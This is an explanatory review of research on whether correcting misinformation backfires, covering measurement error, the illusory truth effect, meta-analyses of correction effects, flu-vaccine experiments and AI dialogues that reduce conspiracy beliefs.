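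The same problem can make a correction look better than it is if researchers recruit only strong believers. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of AI conversations about conspiracy theories, checked for this with a control group that met the same entry requirement but talked to the AI about something else. Belief in the control group fell by just 1.40 points, on a scale where some participants' ratings moved by more than 25.

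### Searching for a group that backfires

Random error largely cancels out in the average of a large group, so it can't easily make a working correction appear to backfire overall. It can do so more easily in a small subgroup. If 16 people read a correction and 16 don't, and their ratings vary as in the model above, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about one point. The gap would have to be at least about two points to be statistically significant, so any chance result that reached significance would also look large. Nyhan and Reifler's 33 conservatives made up two groups of roughly this size.

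Researchers can also test many subgroups. By the usual standard, each test of a correction that does nothing still has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant rise in the false belief, and the same chance of showing a significant fall. The chance of at least one apparent backfire is therefore about 22% in ten independent tests (1 − 0.975¹⁰) and about 40% in twenty. Real subgroups overlap, which usually lowers these figures somewhat. But a reader who sees only the one significant result can't tell how many other tests the researchers ran.

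According to the 2020 review, worldview backfire has appeared almost only in subgroups, and in a different one each time. These subgroups include people with the least favorable attitudes to vaccines, Republicans with a strong interest in politics, and politically knowledgeable supporters of Sarah Palin. In an experiment that used a fictional scenario about politicians misusing public funds, the subgroup was right-wing participants who had paid attention.

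This isn't decisive by itself, because worldview backfire should affect different people on different issues. We would expect Palin's supporters, for example, to defend her claim about "death panels". But the theory doesn't explain why the trait that matters should be party in one study, and political interest, knowledge or attentiveness in others. Choosing the trait after seeing the data would easily explain this variation, and Swire-Thompson and colleagues suspect that researchers did so in some of the studies.

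### Which claims appear to backfire

The 2022 experiments tested the role of measurement error by checking whether the claims that backfired most were the ones people answered least consistently. Swire-Thompson and colleagues recruited Americans through an online research site. The first experiment had 388 people and didn't assign them to groups at random, and the second had 532. The 21 false claims ranged from political ones, adapted from Wood and Porter's attempts to provoke backfire, to the claim that Marmite, a salty British spread, is mostly meat. Each correction repeated the claim, said it was false and explained why in two or three sentences.

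They counted a rise in belief of two or more points after three weeks as backfire, since a smaller one might reflect indecision between neighboring numbers. In the first experiment, an average of 12.65% of people who read a correction showed such a rise, compared with 24.03% of the control group, who read no correction. In the second it was about 14% and 25%. (The article prints the second pair in reverse, but says in the same sentence that the control group had the higher rate.) Rises were therefore about half as common in the corrected group as in the control group, much as in the table above. Seeing the claims twice also slightly raised the control group's average belief, which probably added a little to its figure.

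The rate varied by claim, from about 3% to 34% in the second experiment, but it was never significantly higher with the correction than without it. Only one of 42 comparisons looked like backfire. In the second experiment, people who had read the Marmite correction believed the claim more three weeks later than the control group had at the start. This difference was no longer significant once the researchers allowed for the number of tests.

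Swire-Thompson and colleagues measured each claim's reliability by correlating the two ratings it received from a control group that saw no corrections. The less reliable the ratings were, the more often the correction appeared to backfire among people who read it. The correlation between reliability and backfire rate was −0.61 in the first experiment and −0.73 in the second.

Claims did not backfire significantly more when participants considered them more important, to themselves or to society, or believed them more strongly at the start. In the second experiment, weakly believed claims backfired more. This contradicts the worldview explanation, but regression to the mean would produce it.

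Familiarity at first seemed to explain backfire better. Claims tended to backfire more if they were unfamiliar, or if repetition alone increased belief in them in the control group. But the repetition measure explained nothing beyond what reliability explained. Novelty explained nothing extra in the first experiment and an extra 6.58% of the variation in the second, compared with 71.04% for reliability. Even that effect is doubtful, since the novel claims were also the ones measured unreliably, probably because people answer more or less at random about things they have never thought about, such as Marmite.

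These results are limited evidence against the worldview explanation. The correlation uses only 21 claims, and the analysis compares claims rather than people, so it could miss a minority who cared intensely about a claim that most participants found unimportant. Swire-Thompson and colleagues also didn't measure counterarguing or how threatening people found a correction, and they say future studies should. But the results do show that measurement error can produce almost all the cases in a list of people whose ratings rose, or of claims that "backfired".

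### A backfire rate of 39%

*When Truth Misleads* (Müller and Holzinger, 2026) still uses such rates to argue that fact-checks should take account of how much readers trust institutions. It reports a backfire rate of 39.3% for ordinary fact-checks and 13.6% for its alternative. If that difference were real, it would be a strong argument against simply telling people they are wrong.

The participants were 45 Austrian university students. One group read short summaries of the evidence on three claims, about 5G and health, city trees and air pollution, and vaccines and DNA. The alternative group read three perspectives on each claim, including a skeptical or popular one, and worked out where the perspectives agreed and differed. Everyone in this group got the same texts, whatever their level of trust. A control group thought about the claims without any material.

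Müller and Holzinger counted any movement away from the truth as backfire, so 25.9% of the control group's ratings qualified even though that group saw no correction. The rate for ordinary fact-checks was 13 percentage points higher. The 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from about −4 to 30 points if each rating is treated as coming from a different person. Most students rated more than one claim, so the real uncertainty is probably greater. It is also unclear why the analysis has 158 observations, since 45 students rating three claims should produce at most 135. The average changes in the three groups did not differ significantly (*p* = .44).

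A low backfire rate can also mean that a text had little effect on anyone. The alternative group's average change was exactly zero, and its ratings moved much less in either direction than the fact-check group's.

The scoring may be a bigger problem. The results section treats the vaccine claim as true, so a lower rating counts as a move away from the truth. But according to the appendix, the students rated the statement "Vaccines alter the human genetic material", which is false. If the researchers used the formula they printed, they recorded a backfire whenever the fact-check convinced a student. The fact-check group's average change on this claim, reported as 1.42 points in the wrong direction, would then be the study's largest move toward the truth.

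With the sign reversed for the vaccine claim alone, ratings moved toward the truth by an average of about 0.57 points for ordinary fact-checks, 0.09 for the alternative and zero for the control group. These figures may still understate the fact-checks' effect. The study scored the claim that trees significantly reduce air pollution as true, but the fact-check said the effect was limited and could be harmful in narrow streets. A student who followed that evidence and lowered their rating was therefore scored as moving away from the truth.

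The mistake would also explain why ordinary fact-checks appeared to do the most harm among students who trusted institutions, the people we would most expect to accept them. We would need the raw data to know how the researchers scored the answers. Müller and Holzinger describe the study as a pilot and warn that only five participants distrusted institutions, too few to draw conclusions about the group that concerns them most. As it stands, the difference between 39.3% and 13.6% is not evidence that plain corrections backfire or that the alternative is safer.

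### What would be convincing

*Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement for the American Psychological Association (van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues, 2025), calls backfire effects "fairly rare" and cites both of the Swire-Thompson papers. Swire-Thompson also co-wrote the statement. The phrase "fairly rare" leaves open the possibility that someone could demonstrate a real case.

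To demonstrate backfire convincingly, a study would measure belief before and after the correction, using several questions of known reliability, and compare the results with those of a randomly assigned control group that read an unrelated text. If the researchers expected backfire only in a subgroup, they would need to name it before collecting the data and recruit enough of its members. They would then need to replicate the effect in a new sample.

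The number of participants needed depends heavily on how belief is measured. Suppose a correction really raised belief by half a point in some group, and ratings varied as in the model above. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, researchers would need about 530 members of that group in each condition if they asked one question once. They would need about 280 if they took ratings before and after, and about 70 if each of those ratings averaged four questions.

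Some recent studies come close to this standard. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* repeated an experiment that had reported backfire, using sets of questions instead of single ones, and the backfire did not reappear. *Assessing How Fact‐Checks Influence Accuracy and Consensus Judgments* (Wack, Allan and colleagues, 2026) tested 680 people in the United States, France and South Africa before and after the 2024 Olympics. It compared their belief in false claims they had already seen fact-checked with their belief in new false claims. The difference was 0.068 points on a six-point scale (95% confidence interval −0.045 to 0.181), so any average backfire was probably less than a fifth of a point.

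Distrust of a correction's source may be an exception. In one experiment in *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections*, participants who had reason to be skeptical of the source relied on the false claim significantly more in their written answers than people who saw no correction. One participant reasoned that if "they" said a government deficit wasn't due to a sports arena, it probably was. Random error doesn't explain that reasoning well. But the same participants showed no backfire on the rating scales, so it isn't clear whether the correction strengthened their belief or just gave them an idea to write about.

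## Whether repeating a false claim strengthens it

Familiarity backfire, unlike worldview backfire, could happen to someone who accepts the correction. Suppose a user reads that the flu shot can't cause flu, and believes it. A month later, a friend says they got flu from the shot, and the claim sounds familiar. If the user remembers hearing the claim but not that it was false, they may be more inclined to believe it than if they had never read the correction.

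### Familiarity and forgetting

It is well established that people process a statement more easily when they have encountered it before, and that they tend to take that ease as a sign of truth (Schwarz, Newman and Leach, 2016). Psychologists call the resulting increase in belief the illusory truth effect. It occurs even with statements that contradict what people already know, according to *Correcting vaccine misinformation*. Relying on familiarity is usually sensible, since most of what people hear is true.

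The other half of the explanation is that people forget the context of a claim, such as who made it and whether anyone called it false, sooner than they stop finding the claim familiar. Right after a correction, they remember that the claim was called false, but later they may only find it familiar.

Whether the correction then backfires depends on how large the two effects are. Suppose that reading the myth in a correction adds half a point to belief through familiarity, and that remembering it is false takes off 3 points. If a share *p* of readers still remember the correction, the average effect on belief is

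0.5 − 3*p*

This stays below zero as long as more than about 17% of readers remember. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the illusory truth effect can be real without making corrections backfire.

By the same reasoning, backfire should be more likely after a long delay and among older people, who tend to forget context faster. It should also be more likely with claims that are new to the reader, because a first encounter adds more familiarity than a tenth one.

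### Older adults and the word "false"

Skurnik, Yoon and colleagues (2005), in *How Warnings about False Claims Become Recommendations*, tested 32 people aged 18 to 25 and 32 aged 71 to 86. Participants read health claims on a screen, such as "Aspirin destroys tooth enamel", each followed by the word "true" or "false". Half the claims came up once and half came up three times, with the same label each time. Either 30 minutes or three days later, participants saw the claims again, mixed with new ones, and said whether each was true, false or new. (To avoid teaching anyone false health information, the researchers used only claims that were in fact true, and rotated the labels.)

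| Claims labeled false but remembered as true | Shown once | Shown three times |
|---|---|---|
| Older adults, after 30 minutes | 28% | 17% |
| Older adults, after 3 days | 28% | 40% |
| Younger adults, after 3 days | 24% | 14% |

The extra warnings helped the older adults after half an hour, so these adults must have understood the labels. Three days later, the same warnings made them more likely to remember a false claim as true. General confusion doesn't explain this well, because repetition did not significantly increase the opposite mistake of remembering as false a claim that had been labeled true.

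This study, often cited as evidence that corrections backfire, compared three warnings with one. Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick (2020) point out in *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* that no group went without a warning. Skurnik and colleagues deliberately chose claims that were not obviously true or false, so people who had never seen them might have called 40% or more of them true. The difference is also fairly small in absolute terms. Each participant saw nine false-labeled claims three times and nine once, so the rise from 28% to 40% amounts to about one extra mistake per person.

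In a second experiment, some participants saw claims twice with question marks in place of a label, and learned only on the third showing whether they were true. Twenty minutes later, the older adults in this group remembered 35% of the repeated false claims as true, compared with 24% of those they had seen once. This is closer to what happens when a user hears a rumor several times before asking a chatbot about it, and it suggests that a familiar falsehood is harder to correct. The correction may still have helped, though. Skurnik and colleagues say they can't tell from their data whether one warning is enough to undo the effect of repetition, because every claim eventually got a label.

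### The unpublished flyer experiment

Skurnik, Yoon and Schwarz tested a flyer that set myths about the flu vaccine against facts. Schwarz, Sanna and colleagues (2007) described the experiment in a book chapter, *Metacognitive Experiences and the Intricacies of Setting People Straight*. By Ecker and colleagues' account, participants misremembered a substantial proportion of the myths as facts half an hour after reading the flyer, and their attitudes to the vaccine were more negative than those of people who hadn't seen the flyer.

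This became the most cited evidence for familiarity backfire, but the full study never appeared in a journal. According to *Correcting vaccine misinformation*, it isn't even available as a preprint, so it is hard to check. The comparison with people who saw no flyer also measured attitudes, which can worsen while belief in a myth falls. The result is hard to reconcile with the 2005 study, where repeated warnings caused harm only in older adults and only after three days.

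### How the advice changed

Skurnik and colleagues had already recommended that information campaigns focus on what is true instead of repeating what is false. In 2011 John Cook and Stephan Lewandowsky published the first *Debunking Handbook*, a short guide for communicators that listed the familiarity backfire effect among the things to avoid. The handbook acknowledged that communicators often have to mention a myth so that people know what is being debunked, but advised mentioning it as little as possible. Schwarz and colleagues still gave similar advice in 2016, and also warned about illustrating false claims with anecdotes and pictures.

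The 2020 edition largely withdrew this advice. Cook and BaerbelW report that exhaustive attempts to produce backfire through familiarity alone had failed. They say that repeating a myth while refuting it is safe in many circumstances and can even make the correction more effective, and they tell communicators not to hold back for fear of backfire. Lewandowsky also co-wrote the 2020 paper with Ecker and Chadwick, in which they call the recommendation to avoid repeating myths at all "unwarranted" and cite his own 2011 handbook as one source of it.

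### Tests of the advice

In the most direct test, in 2013, Cameron and others compared several ways of correcting flu-vaccine myths, including the original flyer and a version that gave only the facts. They measured people's knowledge beforehand and again a week later. Ecker and colleagues report that every version reduced misconceptions, the myths-and-facts format most and the facts-only version least. If repeating the myths strengthened belief in them, we would expect the opposite order.

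Ecker, Hogan and Lewandowsky reached a similar result in 2017. They corrected false information from earlier in a report, sometimes hinting at the error and sometimes restating it explicitly. Their paper, *Reminders and Repetition of Misinformation*, reports that all the corrections made people's beliefs more accurate, and that those with the explicit reminder worked best. Ecker's team thinks this is because people who have the claim and the correction in mind together notice the conflict and revise what they believe. *Reminders of Everyday Misinformation Statements Can Enhance Memory* also found a benefit from reminders, at least in the short term, in two experiments with 96 people each.

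These results might not hold for older people or over longer periods, where the theory predicts the most trouble. Swire-Thompson, Ecker and Lewandowsky (2017) tested both. They showed younger and older adults common myths, repeated each myth three times, and tested belief after delays of up to three weeks. In every condition, belief in the myths was lower than before the correction. The improvement faded somewhat, and Poynter (2017) reports that it faded significantly more in people over 65.

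Pluviano and colleagues found a backfire effect in two small studies, with 120 and 60 people. Participants who read vaccine myths set against facts believed the myths more than a control group did. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* reports a larger replication, with 380 people. It added a group that read ten myths labeled as myths, with no facts or explanation, and so should have been especially prone to familiarity backfire. Compared with the control group, these participants' belief in vaccine side effects and in a link with autism did not change significantly, either immediately or a week later. Immediately afterwards, the group that also read the facts believed the myths less, and only 5% of them had become more concerned about vaccines, compared with 20% of the control group. A week later the figures were 12% and 10%, so the advantage had mostly gone.

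### Claims people had never heard

Almost everyone has met the idea that vaccines cause autism, so one more mention adds little familiarity. The 2020 experiments by Ecker and colleagues, with 1,718 people in all, used obscure claims that few participants would have known. Some people saw only fact-checks, which repeated each false claim and marked it "FALSE" without saying why. A week later they rated statements that didn't mention the claims but would seem right to anyone who believed them. A comparison group answered the same questions without having seen anything. Higher scores out of 10 mean reasoning more in line with the false claims:

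| | Saw nothing | Saw fact-checks a week earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 5.06 | 5.40 |
| Experiment 2 | 5.01 | 4.99 |
| Experiment 3, easy side task | 5.11 | 4.74 |
| Experiment 3, demanding side task | 5.11 | 5.08 |

The first row shows a statistically significant backfire effect. It didn't appear when the same participants rated the claims directly (4.38 and 4.39), or when the researchers repeated the experiment with more people. In the third experiment, the fact-checks lowered the score unless people had to memorize a complicated pattern of dots while reading them. Across the three experiments, the scores were about nine times as likely if the fact-checks had no effect after a week as if they had one.

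The researchers recruited the comparison group separately and didn't assign people to it at random, which is a weakness. Ecker and colleagues also suspect that the results varied partly because people may rate such unfamiliar claims less reliably. Still, a large backfire effect would probably have shown up more than once.

Familiarity did seem to work against the corrections. In the second experiment, people tested right after the fact-checks scored 3.65, so the benefit of more than a point was gone a week later. On direct ratings, belief in true claims marked "TRUE" held up over the same week. We would expect this if familiarity supports the label on a true claim and undermines the label on a false one.

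Autry and Duarte (2021), in *Correcting the unknown*, tested denials of claims that nobody had made. A claim stamped "FALSE" makes it obvious that somebody has made it, but their participants read denials such as "the car was not blue" in a story where nothing had suggested that it was. In the first experiment, which used a single story, these readers relied on the denied detail more than readers who saw no mention of it. In the second, which used six stories, the difference was no longer significant.

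The 2023 experiments that recorded the comment about the sports arena were an attempt to repeat this result with more realistic material. In one invented news report, a soccer club's star player misses a match, and the chairman says that a failed drug test was not the reason. This denial did not significantly increase reliance on the idea among readers who had never heard about a drug test. In a second experiment with 604 people, such denials lowered reliance on the false cause immediately but made no difference after a week. The only sign of backfire was in the written answers about distrusted sources.

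The researchers suspect that the blue car result had little to do with familiarity. People expect a speaker to mention something for a reason, so if someone tells you unprompted that a car wasn't blue, you may well wonder whether it was. The same inference could explain why a denial from an athlete's agent or a city spokesperson makes people suspicious, and it would sometimes be reasonable.

### Which myths an AI answer should mention

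Nearly all of this research used written texts rather than chatbots, so applying it to AI answers requires some inference. But a user who says that the flu shot gives people flu already has the claim in mind, so naming it once adds hardly any familiarity. In the closest comparison from the 2020 experiments, people who saw a claim and then a fact-check scored 4.98 a week later, while people who saw only the claim scored 5.51. Those fact-checks gave no reasons, so an answer that explains that the virus in the shot is dead should do better.

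An answer that avoids the myth and only describes how manufacturers make the vaccine leaves the user to work out that it contradicts what they said. Some won't, which may be why the facts-only flyer did worst. But once the answer has named the claim and called it false, there is little reason to repeat it. Ecker and colleagues still advise against unnecessary repetition, because it makes the claim more familiar without making the correction clearer. They also warn that a correction can reinforce a way of framing an issue even when people believe the correction. An official who says there are "no plans for a carbon tax" may convince people of that while encouraging them to think of climate policy as a matter of taxes.

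The situation is different when a user asks only where to get a flu shot and the chatbot adds a list of five vaccine myths. The experiments don't suggest that this would usually strengthen the myths. But if the user has never heard of them, there is no false belief to correct, and any protection against believing them later may disappear within a week. A user who distrusts the chatbot, or wonders why it brought the subject up, may also take the denials as a sign that the myths are partly true.

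Common myths are a partial exception. The flu-shot myth is so widespread that many users who never mention it have probably heard it. If someone asks about the shot's side effects, a chatbot can reasonably bring up the myth and explain why it's wrong, but it can leave out more obscure rumors unless the user asks about them.

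## How much corrections change and what they leave unchanged

Corrections rarely backfire, but that doesn't show that they work well. A correction that lowered average belief in the flu myth from 7 to 6.9 would not have backfired, but it would have had little effect. To judge a chatbot's plain "no", we need to know how much it reduces false belief and for how long.

### A common unit for different experiments

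Experiments measure belief on different scales, so researchers convert the results to a common unit before averaging them. The usual unit is the standardized effect size, *d*:

*d* = (average belief without the correction − average belief with it) ÷ standard deviation of belief

The standard deviation measures how widely users' ratings vary. If uncorrected users average 5 out of 10, corrected users average 4, and the standard deviation is 2.5, then *d* is 0.4. A positive *d* here means the correction worked, and backfire would make it negative. If you drew one user at random from each group, a *d* of 0.4 means the uncorrected user would be the firmer believer about 61% of the time, compared with half the time if the correction had done nothing.

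*Debunking* (Chan, Jones and colleagues, 2017), a meta-analysis, averaged effect sizes across 52 samples with 6,878 people and found that corrections had large effects, with *d* between 1.14 and 1.33. An effect of that size would lower an average of 5 to about 2. In 2018 Nathan Walter and Sheila Murphy reported a smaller average, a correlation of 0.35, or a *d* of about 0.75.

The most likely reason for the gap is the kind of belief that the experiments corrected. In the 2017 meta-analysis, presenting the false claim raised belief by 2.41 to 3.08 standard deviations, so most participants almost certainly didn't believe the claims beforehand, as with details of an invented news story. People have little reason to hold on to a belief about a fictional event that they formed ten minutes ago. Walter and Murphy looked at the two kinds of claim separately and found a correlation of only 0.14 for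 real-world falsehoods, compared with 0.48 for invented ones. Those figures correspond to a *d* of about 0.28 and 1.09, so the two meta-analyses roughly agree on invented claims.

Nyhan adds that publication bias may inflate averages like these. Successful experiments are more likely to be published than failed ones, which a meta-analysis can then miss.

### The dispute over science misinformation

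In 2023 Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín, who had both worked on the 2017 meta-analysis, published another on misinformation about scientific topics such as vaccines and climate change. They concluded that attempts to debunk it "were, on average, not successful". After they corrected some coding mistakes, the average effect was 0.11, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.26. Taken at face value, this would mean that telling users the truth about vaccines may have no effect.

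Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, traced the result to how Chan and Albarracín had averaged two different measurements. The first was the correction effect, which is how much lower belief is with the correction than without it. The second was how much of the false claim's influence persists, which researchers measure by comparing corrected people with people who never saw the claim. Chan and Albarracín gave the second number a minus sign before averaging the two.

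Suppose a user's belief in the flu myth would be 1 out of 10 if they had never heard it, 7 after hearing it, and 4 after a correction. The correction effect is +3 and the persisting influence counts as −3, so the average is zero, even though the correction removed half of the false belief. More generally, if the false claim adds *m* points to belief and the correction removes a share *s* of them,

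average = [*sm* − (1 − *s*)*m*] ÷ 2 = *m*(2*s* − 1) ÷ 2

This equals zero when *s* is one half. A perfect correction scores *m*/2 and a useless one scores −*m*/2.

The behavioral scientist Joe Simmons had made the same criticism a few months earlier in *Meaningless Means #4* (2025), a post on the research methods blog Data Colada. He imagines a dieter who hopes to lose ten pounds and loses five. Nobody would average the five pounds lost with the five not lost and conclude that the diet had no effect. When Simmons analyzed the two measurements separately, the correction effect was 0.48 and the persisting influence was 0.39, both clearly different from zero.

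Chan and Albarracín answered Butler's team in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2025). They don't dispute that corrections reduce belief in false scientific claims. Using a slightly different statistical model, they estimate the correction effect at 0.39 (confidence interval 0.28 to 0.50). They defend the combined average because their registered plan was to study what makes corrections more or less effective. Only 28% of the experiments reported both measurements, so combining the two let them use far more of the data. They add that by "debunking" they meant getting rid of a false belief, not just weakening it.

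A negative average would not necessarily mean backfire, although they say it would. By the formula above, a correction that removed 40% of the false belief would score below zero. A score would indicate backfire only if it were below −*m*/2.

Without publication bias, the results of small studies should scatter evenly around the average. Chan and Albarracín found that weak correction effects seemed to be missing, perhaps because researchers don't publish corrections that fail. In the studies of persisting influence, the missing results seemed to be those where little influence persisted. The combined results looked more even, but combining two sets that lean in opposite directions can have that effect without making either set more accurate. So we have some reason to suspect that 0.39 is too high, but no reason to replace it with 0.11.

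Hu, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Replication of Chan and Albarracín (2023)*, reran the original analysis and got the same main result, but the effect became significant when they used other statistical methods. This difference matters little, because a result above zero on the combined measure might mean only that corrections removed somewhat more than half of the false claim's influence. It might not even mean that, since Simmons attributes the positive average largely to the dataset having more correction effects than persistence effects.

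The two teams also disagree about how much confusion the average has caused. Butler and colleagues judged that 18 of 52 papers had cited it as evidence that corrections of science misinformation have little or no effect. Chan and Albarracín accept only six of those 18. They reject most of the others because those papers referred to the combined effect rather than the correction effect, but that is the confusion Butler's team objected to. One rejected paper says that debunking false information is "rarely effective at best".

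There is little dispute that corrections reduce false beliefs about science by a modest but clear amount, and that much of the false claim's influence remains. Albarracín and Swire-Thompson, who were on opposite sides of this exchange, both co-wrote the American Psychological Association's consensus statement, published two weeks later. In it, van der Linden and colleagues conclude that debunking generally reduces misperceptions without eliminating them.

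Simmons would discard the averages altogether. He thinks the studies are too different for any average of them to mean much, and he tells readers not to cite even his separate figures. This seems too strict about the direction of the effect, since the two teams agree on it. But his warning is fair about the size, because an average of 0.39 across many topics and kinds of correction doesn't predict how much one chatbot's answer about flu shots will change someone's beliefs.

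### Conspiracy theories

Conspiracy beliefs seem to be harder to change. Dolan (2026), in *Data from 28,000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work*, describes a meta-analysis by the psychologist Lukasz Stasielowicz, which covers 56 samples and 27,996 people. The average effect was 0.16. In terms of the random draw described earlier, the results compare as follows:

| Meta-analysis | Average *d* | Chance that the uncorrected person is the firmer believer |
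|---|---|---|
| *Debunking* | 1.14 to 1.33 | 79% to 83% |
| Walter and Murphy, all claims | 0.75 | 70% |
| Walter and Murphy, real-world claims | 0.28 | 58% |
| Chan and Albarracín, correction effect only | 0.39 | 61% |
| Stasielowicz | 0.16 | 55% |

The last row isn't strictly comparable, because Stasielowicz included other approaches, such as teaching people general rules of skepticism. Fact-checking specific claims and offering an alternative explanation of the event worked better than the other approaches. Arguments against vaccine myths reduced conspiracy beliefs about vaccines, but would probably do little to reduce those about government surveillance.

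Stasielowicz told Dolan that some interventions seemed to strengthen conspiracy beliefs, and that a bad intervention can be worse than none. But some negative results are bound to occur by chance. If the true effect is 0.16, an experiment with 50 people in each group will come out negative about one time in five, and many of the studies were too small to detect small effects reliably. Chance may not explain all the negative results, since results varied substantially across studies, but we can't identify harmful interventions from negative results alone.

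### Filling the gap that a correction leaves

The continued influence effect is one reason these averages aren't larger. In Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert's 1994 version of the warehouse-fire story, an early message says a closet contained cans of oil paint and gas cylinders, and a later one says the closet was empty. Many participants still blamed the paint or the gas for the explosions.

The usual explanation is that readers build a mental model of the fire in which the paint and gas caused the explosions and thick smoke. The correction removes that cause without supplying another, so the story no longer makes sense to a reader who accepts that the closet was empty, and the old answer is the only one available. *Debunking health myths on the internet* describes this as the most consistently supported explanation, but also mentions the possibility that the true and false versions both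 stay in memory and compete.

Johnson and Seifert tested whether filling the gap would help by telling some participants that there was evidence of arson. These participants relied much less on the paint and gas than those who learned only that the closet was empty. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* reports that, in later research, corrections that explained what was wrong worked better than those that simply withdrew a claim, and longer explanations seemed to work better than one-sentence ones. The paper recommends giving an alternative that explains as much as the false claim did and is about as complex.

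The 2017 meta-analysis gives mixed support to the advice about detail. More detailed corrections had larger effects, but the false claim also kept more of its influence in the studies that used them. This is a correlation across studies, so researchers may have written more detailed corrections for claims that were harder to dislodge. *Debunking* also found that corrections worked less well when people had already thought of reasons to support the false claim. This resembles the arguing described in the worldview theory, but it weakened the corrections' effect without reversing it.

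People often use the flu myth to explain an illness. Suppose a user had a fever two days after last year's shot. If a chatbot tells them only that the virus in the shot is dead, they lose their explanation for the fever and don't get another. The trials with salt-water shots come closer to providing one, because they show that some people will fall ill in the days after any injection. The chatbot could add that most people get their flu shot in the fall, when colds are going around.

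### How long the change lasts

For years, some of Barack Obama's opponents claimed that he was not born in the United States and so could not legally be president. In April 2011 he released his full birth certificate from Hawaii, and few corrections come with evidence that definitive. Nyhan reports that the share of people who believed he was born in the United States rose immediately, but was back to its earlier level by 2012.

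The polls don't show why the effect disappeared. People may have forgotten about the certificate, or they may have kept hearing the rumor from politicians and commentators they trusted. The polls also had no control group, so the correction may still have been reducing belief in the rumor in 2012.

Corrections lasted longer in some experiments than in others. Ecker and colleagues found that fact-checks of obscure claims had lost their benefit after a week. In Swire-Thompson's 2022 experiments, people who had read a correction three weeks earlier were still about half as likely as the control group to show a marked rise in belief. Swire-Thompson's corrections gave reasons, while Ecker's only said "FALSE". According to a 2025 report by the US National Academies, quoted by Chan and Albarracín, more detailed corrections tend to last longer. But the experiments also differed in other ways, including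 how familiar the claims were.

Many corrections never reach the people who need them. In the weeks before the 2016 US election, fewer than half of the Americans who visited an untrustworthy website also visited a major fact-checking site, according to research that Nyhan cites. Of those who read an article that fact-checkers had examined, only 3% read the fact-check. A chatbot has an advantage because it can correct a false claim as soon as a user brings it up, and again if the claim comes up a month later. The effects of some AI conversations have also lasted longer than a few weeks.

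### When beliefs change but plans don't

Health agencies correct the flu myth mainly to get people vaccinated. Whether this works depends partly on why people believe the myth. Nyhan and Reifler describe two possibilities. If the myth makes people wary of the vaccine, correcting it should make them more willing to get it. But people who already dislike vaccines may accept the myth because it fits that feeling, in which case correcting it will leave the dislike in place.

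Even if the myth does put people off vaccination, correcting it could have an effect too small to detect. In the 2012 experiment described earlier, the correction reduced belief in the myth by 12 percentage points among less worried people. If everyone who gave up the myth became 20 points more likely to intend to vaccinate, intention to vaccinate would rise by only 0.12 × 20 = 2.4 points. With about 260 less worried people in each group, the margin of error was almost 9 points. So the lack of a significant change among them doesn't show that the myth is irrelevant to their decision.

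When people's factual beliefs change, their opinions on policy sometimes change too. Nyhan cites research in which experiments that changed people's belief in climate change were associated with more support for action against it. He also says that findings vary, and that researchers don't yet know on which issues opinions change along with factual beliefs.

### The flu-vaccine experiments

The 2012 experiment is the best-known case in which a correction seemed to improve beliefs but worsen intentions. The correction weakened the myth and, among less worried people, reduced the share who thought the vaccine unsafe from 9% to 5%. It had almost no effect on intention to vaccinate in the sample as a whole, but among the very worried, intention was 19 percentage points lower with the correction than without it.

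Two earlier studies found something similar. In 2014 Nyhan, Reifler and two colleagues reported that telling parents the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine doesn't cause autism reduced belief in the myth, but made the parents with the least favorable attitudes to vaccines less inclined to vaccinate. In a 1996 study of the whooping cough vaccine, accurate information led parents who didn't vaccinate to see the vaccine as less dangerous, but they also felt less inclined to use it.

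Nyhan and Reifler's explanation for the 2012 result was that the very worried people thought of other reasons to avoid the vaccine. But people who were very worried about side effects may well have become less keen simply because the correction listed some, without arguing against anything. After the part about the flu shot, participants read that the nasal spray vaccine contains live, weakened viruses, and that some people had reported chills, tiredness, a sore throat and headaches after using it. The first question after the text was how likely they were to get a flu vaccine, described as a shot or a spray. No group read the refutation without the list of side effects, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

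The drop may also have been partly chance. Each group had only about 75 very worried people, so the gap amounts to roughly 14 people. In the follow-up survey a month later, the estimated effect among the very worried had shrunk from −0.49 to −0.10 (confidence interval −0.70 to 0.50) on the statistical model's scale. But that survey is weak evidence, because 24% of the most worried participants had dropped out, compared with 8% of the least worried.

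Kathryn Haglin repeated the experiment as part of a larger survey about flu vaccines and published the results in 2017. *Why the 'Backfire Effect' on Flu Vaccines Might Not Hold*, a summary of her paper, reports that the correction did not increase false beliefs. That alone settles little, because the correction had not increased them in the original experiment either. It had reduced them, and the result in doubt was the drop in intention to get vaccinated. Swire-Thompson and colleagues count reduced intention as backfire, so their report that Haglin found no backfire is more informative.

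One failed replication doesn't prove that the original drop was a fluke, especially since two earlier studies had results in the same direction as the original. Even if the drop was real, it isn't evidence for a gentler correction, because Nyhan and Reifler didn't test one. The only other message in their experiment described the dangers of flu without mentioning the myth, and it had no significant effect on belief in the myth or intention to vaccinate.

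## What makes an AI system's correction persuasive

In the meta-analysis of 27,996 people, attempts to reduce conspiracy beliefs had an average effect of 0.16 standard deviations. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) reported effects of 1.15 and 0.79 from chatbot conversations that averaged about eight minutes. If those figures are even roughly right, something in the conversations works much better than most corrections.

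### Eight minutes with a chatbot

Participants, all Americans, first described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. The language model GPT-4 Turbo condensed each description into a short statement, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers kept only people who rated their statement 50 or above.

They then randomly assigned these believers either to discuss their theory with the model or to chat with it about an unrelated topic. For the theory discussions, they gave the model each participant's reasons and rating and instructed it to persuade the participant that the theory was wrong. After three rounds of messages, everyone rated their statement again.

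Belief fell 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment, and 12.3 points more in the second. In the first, 27% of the people who discussed their theory ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. Most participants still leaned toward their theory afterwards, but few corrections of real-world beliefs achieve this much. The researchers followed up with people from the first experiment after 10 days and after two months, and found no significant rebound either time. Even if everyone who missed the follow-up had gone back to their original rating, the effect would have been 12.7 points.

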